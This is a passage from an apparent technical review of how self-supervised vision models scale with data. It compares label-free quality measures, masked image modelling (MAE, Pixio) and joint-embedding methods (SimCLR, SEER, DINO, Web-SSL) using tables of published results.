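Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed a measure that needs no labels because they considered the loss values of joint-embedding methods uninformative. RankMe estimates how many directions a network's outputs use. It arranges the outputs for many images in a matrix, takes the matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$ (the strength of each direction) and computes

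$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equally strong directions give a value of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the total strength and the others 1% each, the value is about 1.2.

A low RankMe value indicates dimensional collapse, in which the outputs vary along only a few directions. This limits a linear classifier, which can't create directions that its input lacks. But a high value doesn't show that the directions are useful. Garrido and colleagues call high rank necessary but not sufficient, and recommend comparing only runs of the same method. Within each of three methods, including SimCLR and DINO, choosing settings by RankMe instead of ImageNet labels lowered accuracy by less than half a point on average.

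Effective rank can be misleading within a single run. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, point out that even a random mapping can have a high effective rank. In their I-JEPA runs, rank rose early and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank.

Their alternative, LiDAR, gives less weight to directions in which views of the same image differ, then computes the effective rank of the differences between images. Across a grid of I-JEPA settings, LiDAR's rank correlation with linear-probe accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.58 for RankMe. But RankMe reached 0.75 when Thilak and colleagues computed it on altered images, and when they varied all the settings at random, plain RankMe nearly matched LiDAR (0.83 compared with 0.84).

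Comparing different methods is even harder. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested such measures on 260 vision models, 32 of them self-supervised. Among the self-supervised models, RankMe correlated significantly with accuracy on only two of six datasets. The study computed RankMe on the encoder's output, whereas Garrido and colleagues had used the output of the projection head, which public models usually omit.

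Intrinsic dimension did better, with a significant correlation on five of the six datasets. It uses each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours to estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe the features locally. Lower values went with higher accuracy. This doesn't conflict with wanting a high rank, because a curved surface can extend in many directions and still need few coordinates at any one point. Arputharaj and colleagues still advise caution, because the reliability of every measure depended on the type of network and the training objective.

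*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, October 2026) reported a case in which nearly all such signals failed. Kakati trained small LeJEPA encoders on artificial images generated from three known factors, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted a linear model to predict the factors from the frozen features. In nine of ten runs, the linear model's performance dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak, while the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose.

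The declining runs scored better than runs that had not declined on eight of the eleven label-free signals that Kakati tracked. The checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe always came at or after the start of the decline. Choosing that checkpoint lowered $R^2$, the share of variation in the factors that the linear model explained, by a median of 0.21. Automatic change detection did little better, flagging at most 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs.

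The generator supplied fresh images in every epoch, so this was not overfitting in the textbook sense, and more data would not have prevented it. Giving the two views related but not identical shapes prevented the decline in every run. I-JEPA's late loss of accuracy in the Delft runs might also have a cause other than repeated images.

MAE did not decline in any of ten runs on the same generator. SimCLR learned nothing on it, so the experiment does not show whether contrastive methods decline. The experiment also used a simplified version of LeJEPA. Only three of ten LeJEPA runs declined when the term that prevents collapse had its recommended weight.

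### Repeated text and random masking

Varying the prediction task between passes over the data probably protects against overfitting, and comparing two types of language model can isolate this effect. An autoregressive model predicts each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it, so every pass over a text repeats the same task. A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens and predicts them from the rest, so the task changes with every pass.

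In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for about 4 epochs with autoregressive models and about 100 with diffusion models. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a validation loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500.

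To express the value of repeats, they used a formula from earlier work on autoregressive models. Training for $E$ epochs on $U$ unique tokens is worth as much as

$$D'=U+U R\left(1-e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)$$

fresh tokens, where a larger $R$ means that repeats keep their value for longer. Their fits gave $R$ of about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. A hundred passes over 100 million tokens would then be worth about 3.1 billion fresh tokens to the first kind and 9.1 billion to the second. The formula allows the value of repeats to level off but not to become negative, so it can't describe overfitting. This may be why it fitted the autoregressive models less well.

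Prabhudesai and colleagues concluded that diffusion models benefit from predicting tokens in many orders. Hiding some of the input from an autoregressive model did not improve its loss, but training it on 16 token orders brought its loss close to that of the diffusion models.

Much of the gap came from weak regularisation. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with much stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. The table gives validation losses for 100 million unique tokens. The usual weight decay is 0.1, and the strong setting is 0.8 for the smallest network and 1.6 for the others.

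| Parameters | Autoregressive, usual | Autoregressive, strong | Diffusion, usual | Diffusion, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.95 | 3.47 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| 257 million | 3.88 | 3.42 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| 664 million | 3.82 | 3.37 | 3.68 | 3.39 |

With strong weight decay, the autoregressive models had slightly lower losses than the diffusion models at every size. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so Xu and colleagues treat the two kinds of model as comparable. Diffusion models can also overfit. With the usual weight decay, the 664-million-parameter diffusion model reached its lowest loss after 141 of 500 epochs, and that loss was still higher than the 257-million-parameter model's.

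Xu and colleagues then tested whether masking still helps once weight decay is strong. Their method, masked-input regularisation, trains an autoregressive model on each text $x$ and on a copy $\tilde{x}$ in which up to half the tokens are masked:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}(x)+0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}(\tilde{x})$$

With 16 or 32 epochs on 100 million tokens, the method lowered the validation loss by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. From runs with 200 to 400 million tokens, Xu and colleagues estimate that it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but it needs an extra pass through the network for every batch. The largest gain on a later task was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing gives about 50%, so this gain is less impressive than it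 looks.

Random masking therefore seems to protect against repeated data, but the benefit is modest once other regularisation is strong. Fresh masks could plausibly help MAE and SimMIM tolerate many passes over the same images, but this does not show that contrastive methods tolerate fewer. Both kinds of language model are generative, and they differ in whether the task changes between passes. Contrastive learning resembles the diffusion models in this respect because it draws new views on every pass. The text experiments also have no equivalent of a shortcut for matching views, and they mostly measure the loss, which for InfoNCE is a poor substitute for measuring transfer.

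### Reading the curves

One can distinguish most of these cases by plotting the loss on training images, the loss on held-out images from the same source, and accuracy on a later task at several saved checkpoints. Measuring accuracy requires some labels, but label-free signals cannot safely replace it.

| Training loss | Held-out loss | Transfer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | Rising | Training is unfinished |
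| Falling | Rising | Falling | The encoder is memorising: stop earlier, regularise more, use a smaller network or add images |
| Falling | Rising | Steady | The overfitting may be confined to the decoder or projection head |
| Falling | Falling | Falling | Something other than memorisation: change the views or the training settings before collecting more images |
| Low early on | Low early on | Poor throughout | The task is too easy, probably because of a shortcut or a mask that allows copying |

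The best way to judge whether more images would help is to plot the curves for different dataset sizes against samples seen. While two curves overlap, repeated images work as well as new ones. The curves may separate only later in training, so an early comparison can understate the value of more data. SwinV2-L scored 48.0 on ADE20K after 125,000 updates of pretraining on either half or all of ImageNet, but after 500,000 updates the full dataset was ahead by 0.8 points.

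## Does masked prediction stop improving with more data?

Once a masked model has enough images to avoid memorising them, more images may not help much. Xie and colleagues found almost no gain from ImageNet-22K over ImageNet. *Delving Deeper into Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested much larger collections and concluded that the benefit mostly ends at about 10 million images. Other studies have found gains well past that point, though not on every test.

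### From half a million to 100 million web images

Lu and colleagues drew subsets of increasing size from Coyo-700M, a collection of captioned web images, and pretrained ViTs on each, using fewer epochs for the two largest. The table lists the number of samples seen (epochs times images) and the scores of their ViT-L. LVIS is an object-detection test with more than 1,200 categories, scored out of 100, and the last column covers only its rare categories.

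| Unique images | Epochs | Samples seen | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNet, linear probe | LVIS, all | LVIS, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 300 | 150 million | 82.18% | 32.60% | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| 1 million | 300 | 300 million | 84.52% | 48.36% | 39.1 | 29.0 |
| 5 million | 300 | 1.5 billion | 86.11% | 78.62% | 46.3 | 35.8 |
| 10 million | 90 | 900 million | 86.18% | 78.85% | 46.3 | 36.5 |
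| 100 million | 15 | 1.5 billion | 86.24% | 79.13% | 47.3 | 39.8 |

Fine-tuned accuracy rose by almost four points between 0.5 and 5 million images, but the number of samples seen in training also rose tenfold. The model trained on the smallest subset saw fewer than half as many samples as El-Nouby and colleagues used when training on 12,800 images. Longer training therefore probably explains some of the early rise. Lu and colleagues attribute a dip on iNaturalist 2018, from 81.1% to 80.6%, to the run on 10 million images being shorter than the run on 5 million.

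The runs on 5 million and 100 million images can be compared directly because both processed 1.5 billion samples. Using twenty times as many images raised fine-tuned accuracy by only 0.13 points and linear-probe accuracy by half a point. Fine-tuned accuracy fell by 0.06 points for the smaller ViT-B and rose by 0.25 points for the larger ViT-H.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, 300 passes over 5 million images worked about as well as 15 passes over 100 million. This falls short of showing that improvement stops at 10 million images, because repeating images does little harm until a network starts to memorise them. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, half of ImageNet was as good as all of it after 400 passes but had fallen behind after 800. Lu and colleagues may have stopped training before the extra images could matter. However, when they used a stronger prediction target on 100 million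 images, going from 10 to 15 passes raised accuracy only from 86.90% to 86.94%, so something other than the number of images seems to have limited accuracy.

### A ceiling set by the teacher

The prediction target is one possible explanation. In these runs, Lu and colleagues trained each network to reproduce the output of a frozen CLIP encoder for every patch, visible or hidden, rather than to predict pixels. This is latent prediction with a fixed teacher. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images, so even the network that saw 5 million images benefited indirectly from a far larger collection. Once a network reproduces CLIP's output well, training it on more images adds little.

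Changing the teacher raised accuracy more than adding images did. With 100 million images, accuracy rose from 86.24% to 86.66% when the teacher was a larger CLIP encoder, and to 86.94% when it was EVA, which has a billion parameters. The student's patches also shrank from 16 to 14 pixels, which probably accounts for some of the gain. With EVA as teacher, going from 5 million to 100 million images added 0.03 points.

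Lu and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with pixel targets, pretraining ViT-B once on ImageNet and once on ImageNet-22K. With ImageNet-22K, fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.9% to 82.7%, while detection on COCO rose from 50.3 to 51.1 and segmentation on ADE20K from 44.2 to 45.2. The ImageNet-22K run was also longer, with about three times as many samples, which could explain the gains in detection and segmentation.

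Rare objects are the clearest exception to the plateau. With the number of samples seen during training held equal, increasing the dataset from 5 to 100 million images raised the LVIS score by 4.0 points for rare categories and by 0.2 for frequent ones. One would expect this if performance were limited by the number of examples of each kind of object. A category that appears in one web image per million has about five examples in the smaller subset and a hundred in the larger, while a common category has plenty in both. Scores on tests dominated by common categories can therefore level off while the network is still learning about rare ones.

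### Three billion Instagram images

Singh, Duval and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *The effectiveness of MAE pre-pretraining for billion-scale pretraining*, using ordinary MAE with pixel targets. They pretrained networks on either ImageNet or 3 billion Instagram images, then fine-tuned each one. Each cell gives the score after ImageNet pretraining, then the score after Instagram pretraining.

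| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 83.5% → 83.5% | 75.0% → 74.7% | 43.0 → 42.9 |
| ViT-L | 307 million | 86.0% → 86.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 49.2 → 49.0 |
| ViT-H | 632 million | 86.9% → 87.4% | 82.8% → 84.0% | 51.5 → 52.7 |
| ViT-2B | 1.9 billion | 87.4% → 87.8% | 84.5% → 85.6% | – → 53.6 |

Training on more than two thousand times as many images did not improve ViT-B, but it improved ViT-H by between 0.5 and 1.2 points. Testing only ViT-B would therefore have suggested complete saturation. The number of samples seen also differs here, since 1,600 epochs of ImageNet come to about 2 billion samples and the Instagram runs used 5 billion. Singh and colleagues' claim that MAE scales with dataset size is therefore partly a claim about training length.

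Larger and more varied data did not improve every score. Pretraining ViT-L on the Instagram images instead of ImageNet-21K (essentially the same collection as ImageNet-22K) raised accuracy after fine-tuning on Kinetics-400, a test of recognising human actions in video, from 80.5% to 82.7%. But it lowered accuracy on an ImageNet linear probe from 68.8% to 65.1%.

Singh and colleagues mainly wanted MAE for "pre-pretraining", a first stage before training a network to predict the hashtags of 3 billion images. ImageNet was enough for this stage, since ViT-H reached 89.4% after pre-pretraining on ImageNet and 89.3% after pre-pretraining on Instagram. The result resembles Kong and Zhang's finding that MAE needs very few images to prepare a network for further training. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes an industrial-scale pipeline that still uses this recipe, starting with MAE, then moving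 on to hashtags and finally captions.

### Redesigning the masked autoencoder

Yang and colleagues argue that MAE's original design was poorly suited to large networks and large datasets. Their model Pixio, from December 2025, still predicts pixels but has a deeper decoder, larger mask blocks and more summary tokens. They tested these changes by pretraining a ViT-H on ImageNet-21K for about 5 billion samples and freezing the encoder. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. Depth error is the typical error, in metres, when a network estimates distances in indoor photographs from the NYUv2 dataset.

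| Design | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | Depth error | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MAE, 8-block decoder | 35.3% | 0.431 | 35.8 |
| 32-block decoder | 55.8% | 0.410 | 40.4 |
| Masks of 2 × 2 patches | 63.3% | 0.358 | 44.5 |
| Four summary tokens | 75.1% | 0.360 | 44.8 |

In the published MAE version of ViT-H, the best features are not in the last of the encoder's 32 blocks. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet is 62.1% at block 24 and 55.0% at block 32. Yang and colleagues think this is because the last blocks help with reconstruction, and they had the decoder do more of it than He and colleagues did. With a 32-block decoder, the last block of their largest encoder did nearly as well as the best block on most tests. But when they widened the decoder by half and gave it 48 blocks, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell to 32.0%, lower than with the original design. They suspect that such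 a powerful decoder leaves the encoder little to learn, as Plotnikov suspected of I-JEPA's deeper predictor.

Pixio masks square blocks of patches instead of single patches, which makes copying harder and leaves the visible parts in larger pieces with more context. This change did the most for depth estimation, and it helped even more with the original decoder, where it cut the depth error from 0.431 to 0.362. Blocks of 4 × 4 patches worked about as well as 2 × 2 overall, but 8 × 8 blocks did poorly, presumably because nothing visible was near enough to predict from.

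Yang and colleagues reasoned that MAE's single summary token can't hold the type of scene, the objects, the style and the camera position all together, so they added more tokens. Going from one to four raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by almost 12 points but barely changed results on depth and segmentation. The extra tokens improved the summary that the nearest-neighbour test relies on, while the patch features were apparently about as good before. A good part of MAE's weakness on that test therefore came from how the network summarises an image.

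Several other ideas failed, including masking ratios that varied from image to image and reconstructing the visible patches as well as the hidden ones.

Yang and colleagues then trained both designs on 2 billion web images, again for 5 billion samples. Setting these runs beside the earlier ones separates the effect of the design from that of the data:

| Design | Pretraining images | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | Depth error | ADE20K |
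|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MAE | 13 million | 35.3% | 0.431 | 35.8 |
| Original MAE | 2 billion | 37.9% | 0.392 | 37.2 |
| Pixio | 13 million | 75.1% | 0.360 | 44.8 |
| Pixio | 2 billion | 59.5% | 0.321 | 46.8 |

Training on the web images cut the depth error by 0.039 with either design, and the redesign cut it by 0.071 on either dataset. The original MAE was therefore still improving with new data on this test, though its error was much higher than the redesign's. These are single runs, and the exact match in the reductions is surely luck.

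### Better depth, worse ImageNet

Pixio's ImageNet score fell by almost 16 points when it was trained on the larger collection. A comparison of five image sources shows where the drop occurred. Each run processed 5 billion samples, so the number of passes over the data varies greatly.

| Pretraining images | Number | Passes | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | Depth error | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
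| ImageNet | 1.3 million | about 3,900 | 77.2% | 0.395 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-21K | 13 million | about 400 | 75.2% | 0.360 | 44.8 |
| YFCC100M | 99 million | about 50 | 59.2% | 0.345 | 44.6 |
| Web images, unfiltered | 2 billion | 2.5 | 54.2% | 0.351 | 44.7 |
| Web images, curated | 2 billion, before curation | at least 2.5 | 59.5% | 0.321 | 46.8 |

When the pretraining data changed from ImageNet to curated web images, the depth error fell from 0.395 to 0.321, but ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 77.2% to 59.5%. The two tests measure different things, so one result can improve while the other gets worse. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already seen, thousands of times, the labelled photographs that the nearest-neighbour test relies on, and all 5 billion of its samples came from the thousand classes in the test. Only a small share of the samples from the web collection would resemble ImageNet,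 so the network gets much less training in telling those classes apart.

Estimating distances in a room depends more on how walls, floors and furniture fit together. ImageNet photographs mostly show one central object, so they provide less training for this task. This explanation is an inference from the scores, but the result for YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photographs, fits it. Accuracy on ImageNet had already dropped to 59.2% with YFCC100M, and it barely changed with the curated web images. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from training on images from outside ImageNet, rather than from the number of images.

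More training doesn't fully repair the score. Yang and colleagues' largest encoder, with 5.4 billion parameters, reached 68.4% after processing 20 billion samples. The score also doesn't rise consistently with size among the smaller encoders they trained to imitate it. The one with 303 million parameters scored 67.7% and the one with 631 million scored 63.2%, although the larger one was better at depth and segmentation.

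The table also shows a real plateau. Between ImageNet-21K and the unfiltered web images, the collection grew about 150-fold, yet the ADE20K score stayed within 0.2 points and the depth error improved by only 0.009. Curation ended the plateau without adding images. The unfiltered collection contains many product pictures, which a masked model reconstructs easily, and many images that are mostly text. Yang and colleagues measured each image's reconstruction loss with an earlier version of Pixio and kept the image with a probability that rose with its loss. They also removed images with very few colours, because text can be hard to reconstruct even when it has little visual variety.

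Lu and colleagues had found that selecting images made little difference. When they chose Coyo images whose captions resembled ImageNet's class names, ImageNet accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points at every size. Their method favours certain subjects, whereas Yang and colleagues' method favours images that are hard to predict. Difficulty could plausibly matter more for a network that learns by prediction, but the CLIP targets in Lu and colleagues' experiment could also explain the different results.

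### Pixio against DINOv3

DINOv3, a joint-embedding model, is the obvious model to compare with Pixio at this scale. The comparison uses a Pixio encoder with 631 million parameters and a DINOv3 encoder with 841 million, each trained to imitate a much larger model of its own kind.

| Task | Better score | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, indoor (NYUv2), frozen encoder | Lower | 0.320 | 0.268 |
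| Depth, streets (KITTI), frozen encoder | Lower | 2.386 | 2.210 |
| Depth on unseen data, indoor (DIODE) | Lower | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Depth on unseen data, streets (KITTI) | Lower | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| Depth on unseen data, animated film (Sintel) | Lower | 0.393 | 0.535 |
| Camera position, indoor (ScanNet++) | Higher | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K, large output network | Higher | 52.3 | 53.6 |
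| Segmentation, ADE20K, linear output layer | Higher | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Segmentation, satellite (LoveDA), large output network | Higher | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| Segmentation, satellite (LoveDA), linear output layer | Higher | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Robot control, average of four tests | Higher | 75.3 | 78.4 |

Pixio's advantage is largest on tasks that depend on geometry. Segmentation is close to a tie, and which model leads depends on what the researchers put on top of the encoder. In robot control, Pixio was ahead on three of the four tests and one point behind on the fourth. Yang and colleagues attribute its weaker results on street scenes to their training data, which has no dedicated set of driving photographs, whereas DINOv2's included over a million.

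DINOv3 also beats Pixio on ImageNet with a linear probe, though the gap narrows considerably when the last encoder block is fine-tuned. But DINOv3's developers repeated ImageNet's training images until they made up about 10% of its training data, while Pixio's developers didn't deliberately include any. Pretraining on ImageNet raised Pixio's own score a lot, so DINOv3's lead can't all be credited to its joint-embedding objective.

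### Video, brain scans and image generators

Experiments on video give further evidence that whether masked prediction appears to scale depends on the test. Carreira, Gokay and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling 4D Representations*, attribute the common belief that MAE scales poorly to tests about naming things, such as recognising actions. They pretrained simplified video MAEs with 20 million to 22 billion parameters on 170 million web videos, and added tests of depth, camera position and tracking.

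Results on every test improved with model size. The relative depth error of the frozen models fell from 0.205 to 0.084, and action recognition accuracy on Kinetics-700 rose from 28.1% to 58.0%. The largest model had the best results of those compared on depth, camera position and tracking. On action recognition, it scored well below SigLIP, an image model trained with captions, which reached 66.4%.

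Carreira and colleagues also varied how long they trained their 4-billion-parameter model. Increasing training from 250 million clips to 1 billion cut the depth error from 0.139 to 0.094 and improved object tracking from 74.7 to 78.0. Point tracking peaked at 500 million clips. All the clips came from the same 170 million videos, but a billion clips averages about six short extracts per video, so most of the footage was new.

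Masked prediction also improved with more data on brain scans. *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (2025) reports that an MAE's loss on held-out scans fell as a power law with dataset size, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by a constant factor. Results on most later tests also improved. Making the network larger stopped helping at around 37 million parameters.

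Other generative methods show similarly regular gains. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict tiny images one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts words. From small runs, they forecast that a run with five times the computation would reach 46.39% on an ImageNet linear probe, and it reached 46.41%. They estimate that reaching 80% would take about $10^{24}$ operations. MAE gets comparable results with $4.6 \times 10^{20}$, about two thousand times fewer. Yan and colleagues conclude that computation will limit this method long before the supply of images does.

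*Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, with up to 2 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of computation, the best balance was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. At 1,024 tokens per image, a network with 2 billion parameters should process about 390 million images. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet also rose predictably. The models also learn from captions, so they are not purely self-supervised.

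Both studies found that, for a given network, recognition needs less data than generation. Yan and colleagues estimate that the data should grow three to five times faster for generation than for recognition. *Know, then Draw* (2026) suggests different balances of network size and data for learning about images and for generating them. A dataset large enough for good ImageNet features may therefore be too small for a good image generator.

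A network can still overfit when the dataset is too small for its size. In *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026), the largest encoder began to overfit ImageNet after 200 epochs but kept improving when trained on a larger collection.

Labels can also hide the benefit of pretraining. *MaskedVGGT* (2026) reports that, at all three scales tested, masked pretraining improved networks that reconstruct 3D scenes from several photographs. At the largest scale, the advantage shrank on one benchmark, DL3DV, but stayed substantial on datasets the network had not trained on.

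### Objective, design, data or test?

Much of the apparent saturation in masked prediction comes from how models are evaluated. Fine-tuned ImageNet scores barely change as pretraining data grows, even in experiments where results on rare objects, depth or camera position improve. Evaluating frozen features on ImageNet favors ImageNet pretraining so strongly that it can make pretraining on a larger, more varied collection appear worse.

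MAE's original design lowered its scores at every dataset size, but at least for depth it didn't reduce the gain from new images. Yang and colleagues found a plateau between 13 million and 2 billion images, but the data caused it, since a better selection of images ended it. The cause of Lu and colleagues' plateau is less clear. A frozen teacher, a fairly short training schedule or an insensitive test could each have produced it, and none of these is inherent to predicting pixels.

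If pixel prediction has a limit of its own, it is probably in recognizing what a picture shows. V-JEPA, a video model that predicts latent representations, scored 57.0% on Kinetics-700 with 635 million parameters, while Carreira and colleagues' pixel-predicting model needed 22 billion to reach 58.0%. The pixel-predicting model's accuracy was still rising with model size, so pixel prediction can still improve at learning categories, but it needs a much larger model. Finding a true limit would require training a large pixel-predicting network on nested subsets of one varied collection, for several lengths of time at each subset size, which none of these studies did.

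## Do contrastive and joint-embedding models keep improving with more data?

Some joint-embedding models have kept improving well past a billion samples, but only on certain tests, and the largest of these models aren't purely contrastive. SimCLR is purely contrastive, but the main study of how it scales with data stopped at a million images and found little benefit from going beyond half a million.

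### From a billion random photographs to SimCLR's plateau

In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*, Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained a joint-embedding model, SEER, on a billion random Instagram images to test whether such a method could learn from images they had neither filtered nor checked for duplicates. SEER uses SwAV, which sorts images into clusters during training and has the network predict the cluster of one view of an image from another view. SwAV spreads each batch evenly over the clusters, which prevents collapse without negatives.

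The largest SEER network, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 84.2% accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The best earlier result, from a version of SimCLR pretrained on ImageNet, was 83.1%. With the same network and frozen features, replacing ImageNet with almost 800 times as many Instagram images raised results by 2.0 points on scenes (Places205) and 1.0 on OpenImages, but lowered them by 0.3 on iNaturalist.

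Goyal and colleagues also tested the effect of unique images separately from that of training length. They gave two smaller networks the same number of updates on a million images (1,000 epochs), 32 million (32 epochs) or a billion (one epoch). About ten times as many images as ImageNet has were enough for good results. A larger network was still improving after processing a billion samples, so much of the benefit of a billion images came from the long training run they allowed. Lu and colleagues found that masked prediction levelled off at a similar dataset size, around 10 million images. On this evidence, the two families don't differ much.

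In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2022) used SimCLR to pretrain a ResNet-50 on nested subsets of 50,000 to 1 million images from each of ImageNet, Places365 (scenes) and iNat21 (plants and animals). Going from 50,000 to 250,000 images often added more than 10 points, while going from 500,000 to 1 million typically added no more than one or two. Training also took proportionally longer on the larger subsets, so even that small gain may partly reflect extra updates.

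At one or two points per doubling, accuracy is still rising, but slowly. Kuleshov's MoCo gained 1.33 points per doubling on much smaller datasets. SimCLR also had plenty of room to improve on iNat21, where it reached 49.3% and a supervised network reached 79.1%. A ResNet-50 has only about 24 million parameters, and Cole and colleagues suggest that such standard networks may be unable to use very large datasets.

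The kind of image used for pretraining mattered far more than adding the last half million images. Each row of the table is a SimCLR model pretrained on a million images from one collection, and each column is a linear probe. GLC20 consists of satellite and aerial images, and its results are scored by average precision.

| Pretraining images | iNat21 | ImageNet | Places365 | GLC20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
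| iNat21 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 71.6 |
| Places365 | 29.2 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 69.3 |
| GLC20 | 18.7 | 37.2 | 32.9 | 76.9 |

Pretraining on the matching collection gave the best results every time, by up to 12.5 points. Pooling the collections before pretraining did not improve results significantly, so SimCLR did not learn more general features from the extra variety.

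### Web-SSL: 2 billion images, seen up to four times

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published comparison of this kind. They trained networks of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a web collection assembled earlier by other researchers to reproduce CLIP's training data. They trained some with the DINOv2 recipe (Web-DINO), some with MAE (Web-MAE), and some with CLIP, which also used the images' captions.

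To test an encoder, they froze it, connected it to a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained the language model to answer questions about pictures. The score is an average over 16 benchmarks in four groups. The last column gives the scores for Web-DINO trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet.

| Parameters | Web-DINO | Web-MAE | CLIP | Web-DINO, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 49.2 | 52.3 | 46.4 |
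| 2 billion | 50.8 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 50.9 | 53.2 | 46.4 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 46.3 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | – | 53.0 | – |

Larger networks improved both Web-DINO and Web-MAE when they were trained on web images, but not when they were trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet runs processed about 384 million samples and the web-image runs 2 billion, so shorter training could explain part of the gap in overall performance. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) reports a similar result with DINOv2 on ImageNet. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 69.0% with a small ViT to 80.7% with a ViT-L, then dropped to 74.6% with the billion-parameter ViT-g, which trained for three times as many epochs. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting but gives no held-out loss to confirm this.

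Fan and colleagues then varied the training length of the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO. The first four scores come from the question-answering groups. The ADE20K score and the depth error on indoor photographs come from linear layers on the frozen encoder.

| Samples seen | Passes | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | ADE20K | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 73.4 | 46.5 | 26.7 | 57.5 | – | – |
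| 2 billion | 1 | 74.4 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 61.5 | 49.1 | 0.380 |
| 4 billion | 2 | 74.7 | 48.2 | 35.6 | 59.0 | 47.4 | 0.416 |
| 8 billion | 4 | 74.5 | 48.0 | 39.4 | 59.1 | 42.1 | 0.491 |

Among the question groups, only text and charts kept improving as the data grew. General questions levelled off at 4 billion samples and knowledge questions at 2 billion. Vision-centric questions, such as counting objects or judging which is closer, peaked at 2 billion and then lost more than two points. The overall average rose from 53.9 to 55.2, but it would have fallen without the text and chart questions. Segmentation and depth estimation got steadily worse, while ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 86.0% to 86.5%.

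The collection holds 2 billion images, so the runs of 4 and 8 billion samples repeat them. Only the step from 1 to 2 billion samples adds new images, and it also doubles the training length. The study is good evidence that a large joint-embedding model can keep learning from repeated images, but it doesn't show what would happen with 8 billion different ones. Fan and colleagues varied only the network size for Web-MAE, so its data scaling can't be compared with Web-DINO's. At 5 billion parameters, Web-MAE did better than Web-DINO with text and charts (32.7 against 30.2) and worse in the other three groups.

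Many web images contain writing, and Fan and colleagues suspected that scores on text kept improving because a big network gradually learns to use it. They used a small vision-language model to select the images that show charts, tables or documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection, or about 26 million images. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO on these for 2 billion samples, or roughly 77 passes. Its score on text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above the 36.1 of a CLIP model of the same size trained on the full collection. Its score on general questions fell by 2.1 points, but its average rose by 2.9. With the 1-billion-parameter network, the average rose by only 0.4.

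26 million well-chosen images beat 2 billion unselected ones on a score in which text counts for a quarter. Much like Cole and colleagues' table, this result reflects how well the data match the test, so it is hard to read any single curve as the general effect of more data.

### How DINOv2 and DINOv3 chose their images

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, made selection part of the method. They started with 1.2 billion web images and a set of curated collections such as ImageNet-22K. A pretrained network turned every image into a vector. After removing near-duplicates, they retrieved the web images closest to the curated ones, typically four for each, and ended up with 142 million. To see what this achieved, they trained a ViT-g for the same number of updates on three datasets:

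| Pretraining images | Number | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | Places205 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22K | 14 million | 85.9 | 81.1 | 67.0 | 46.6 |
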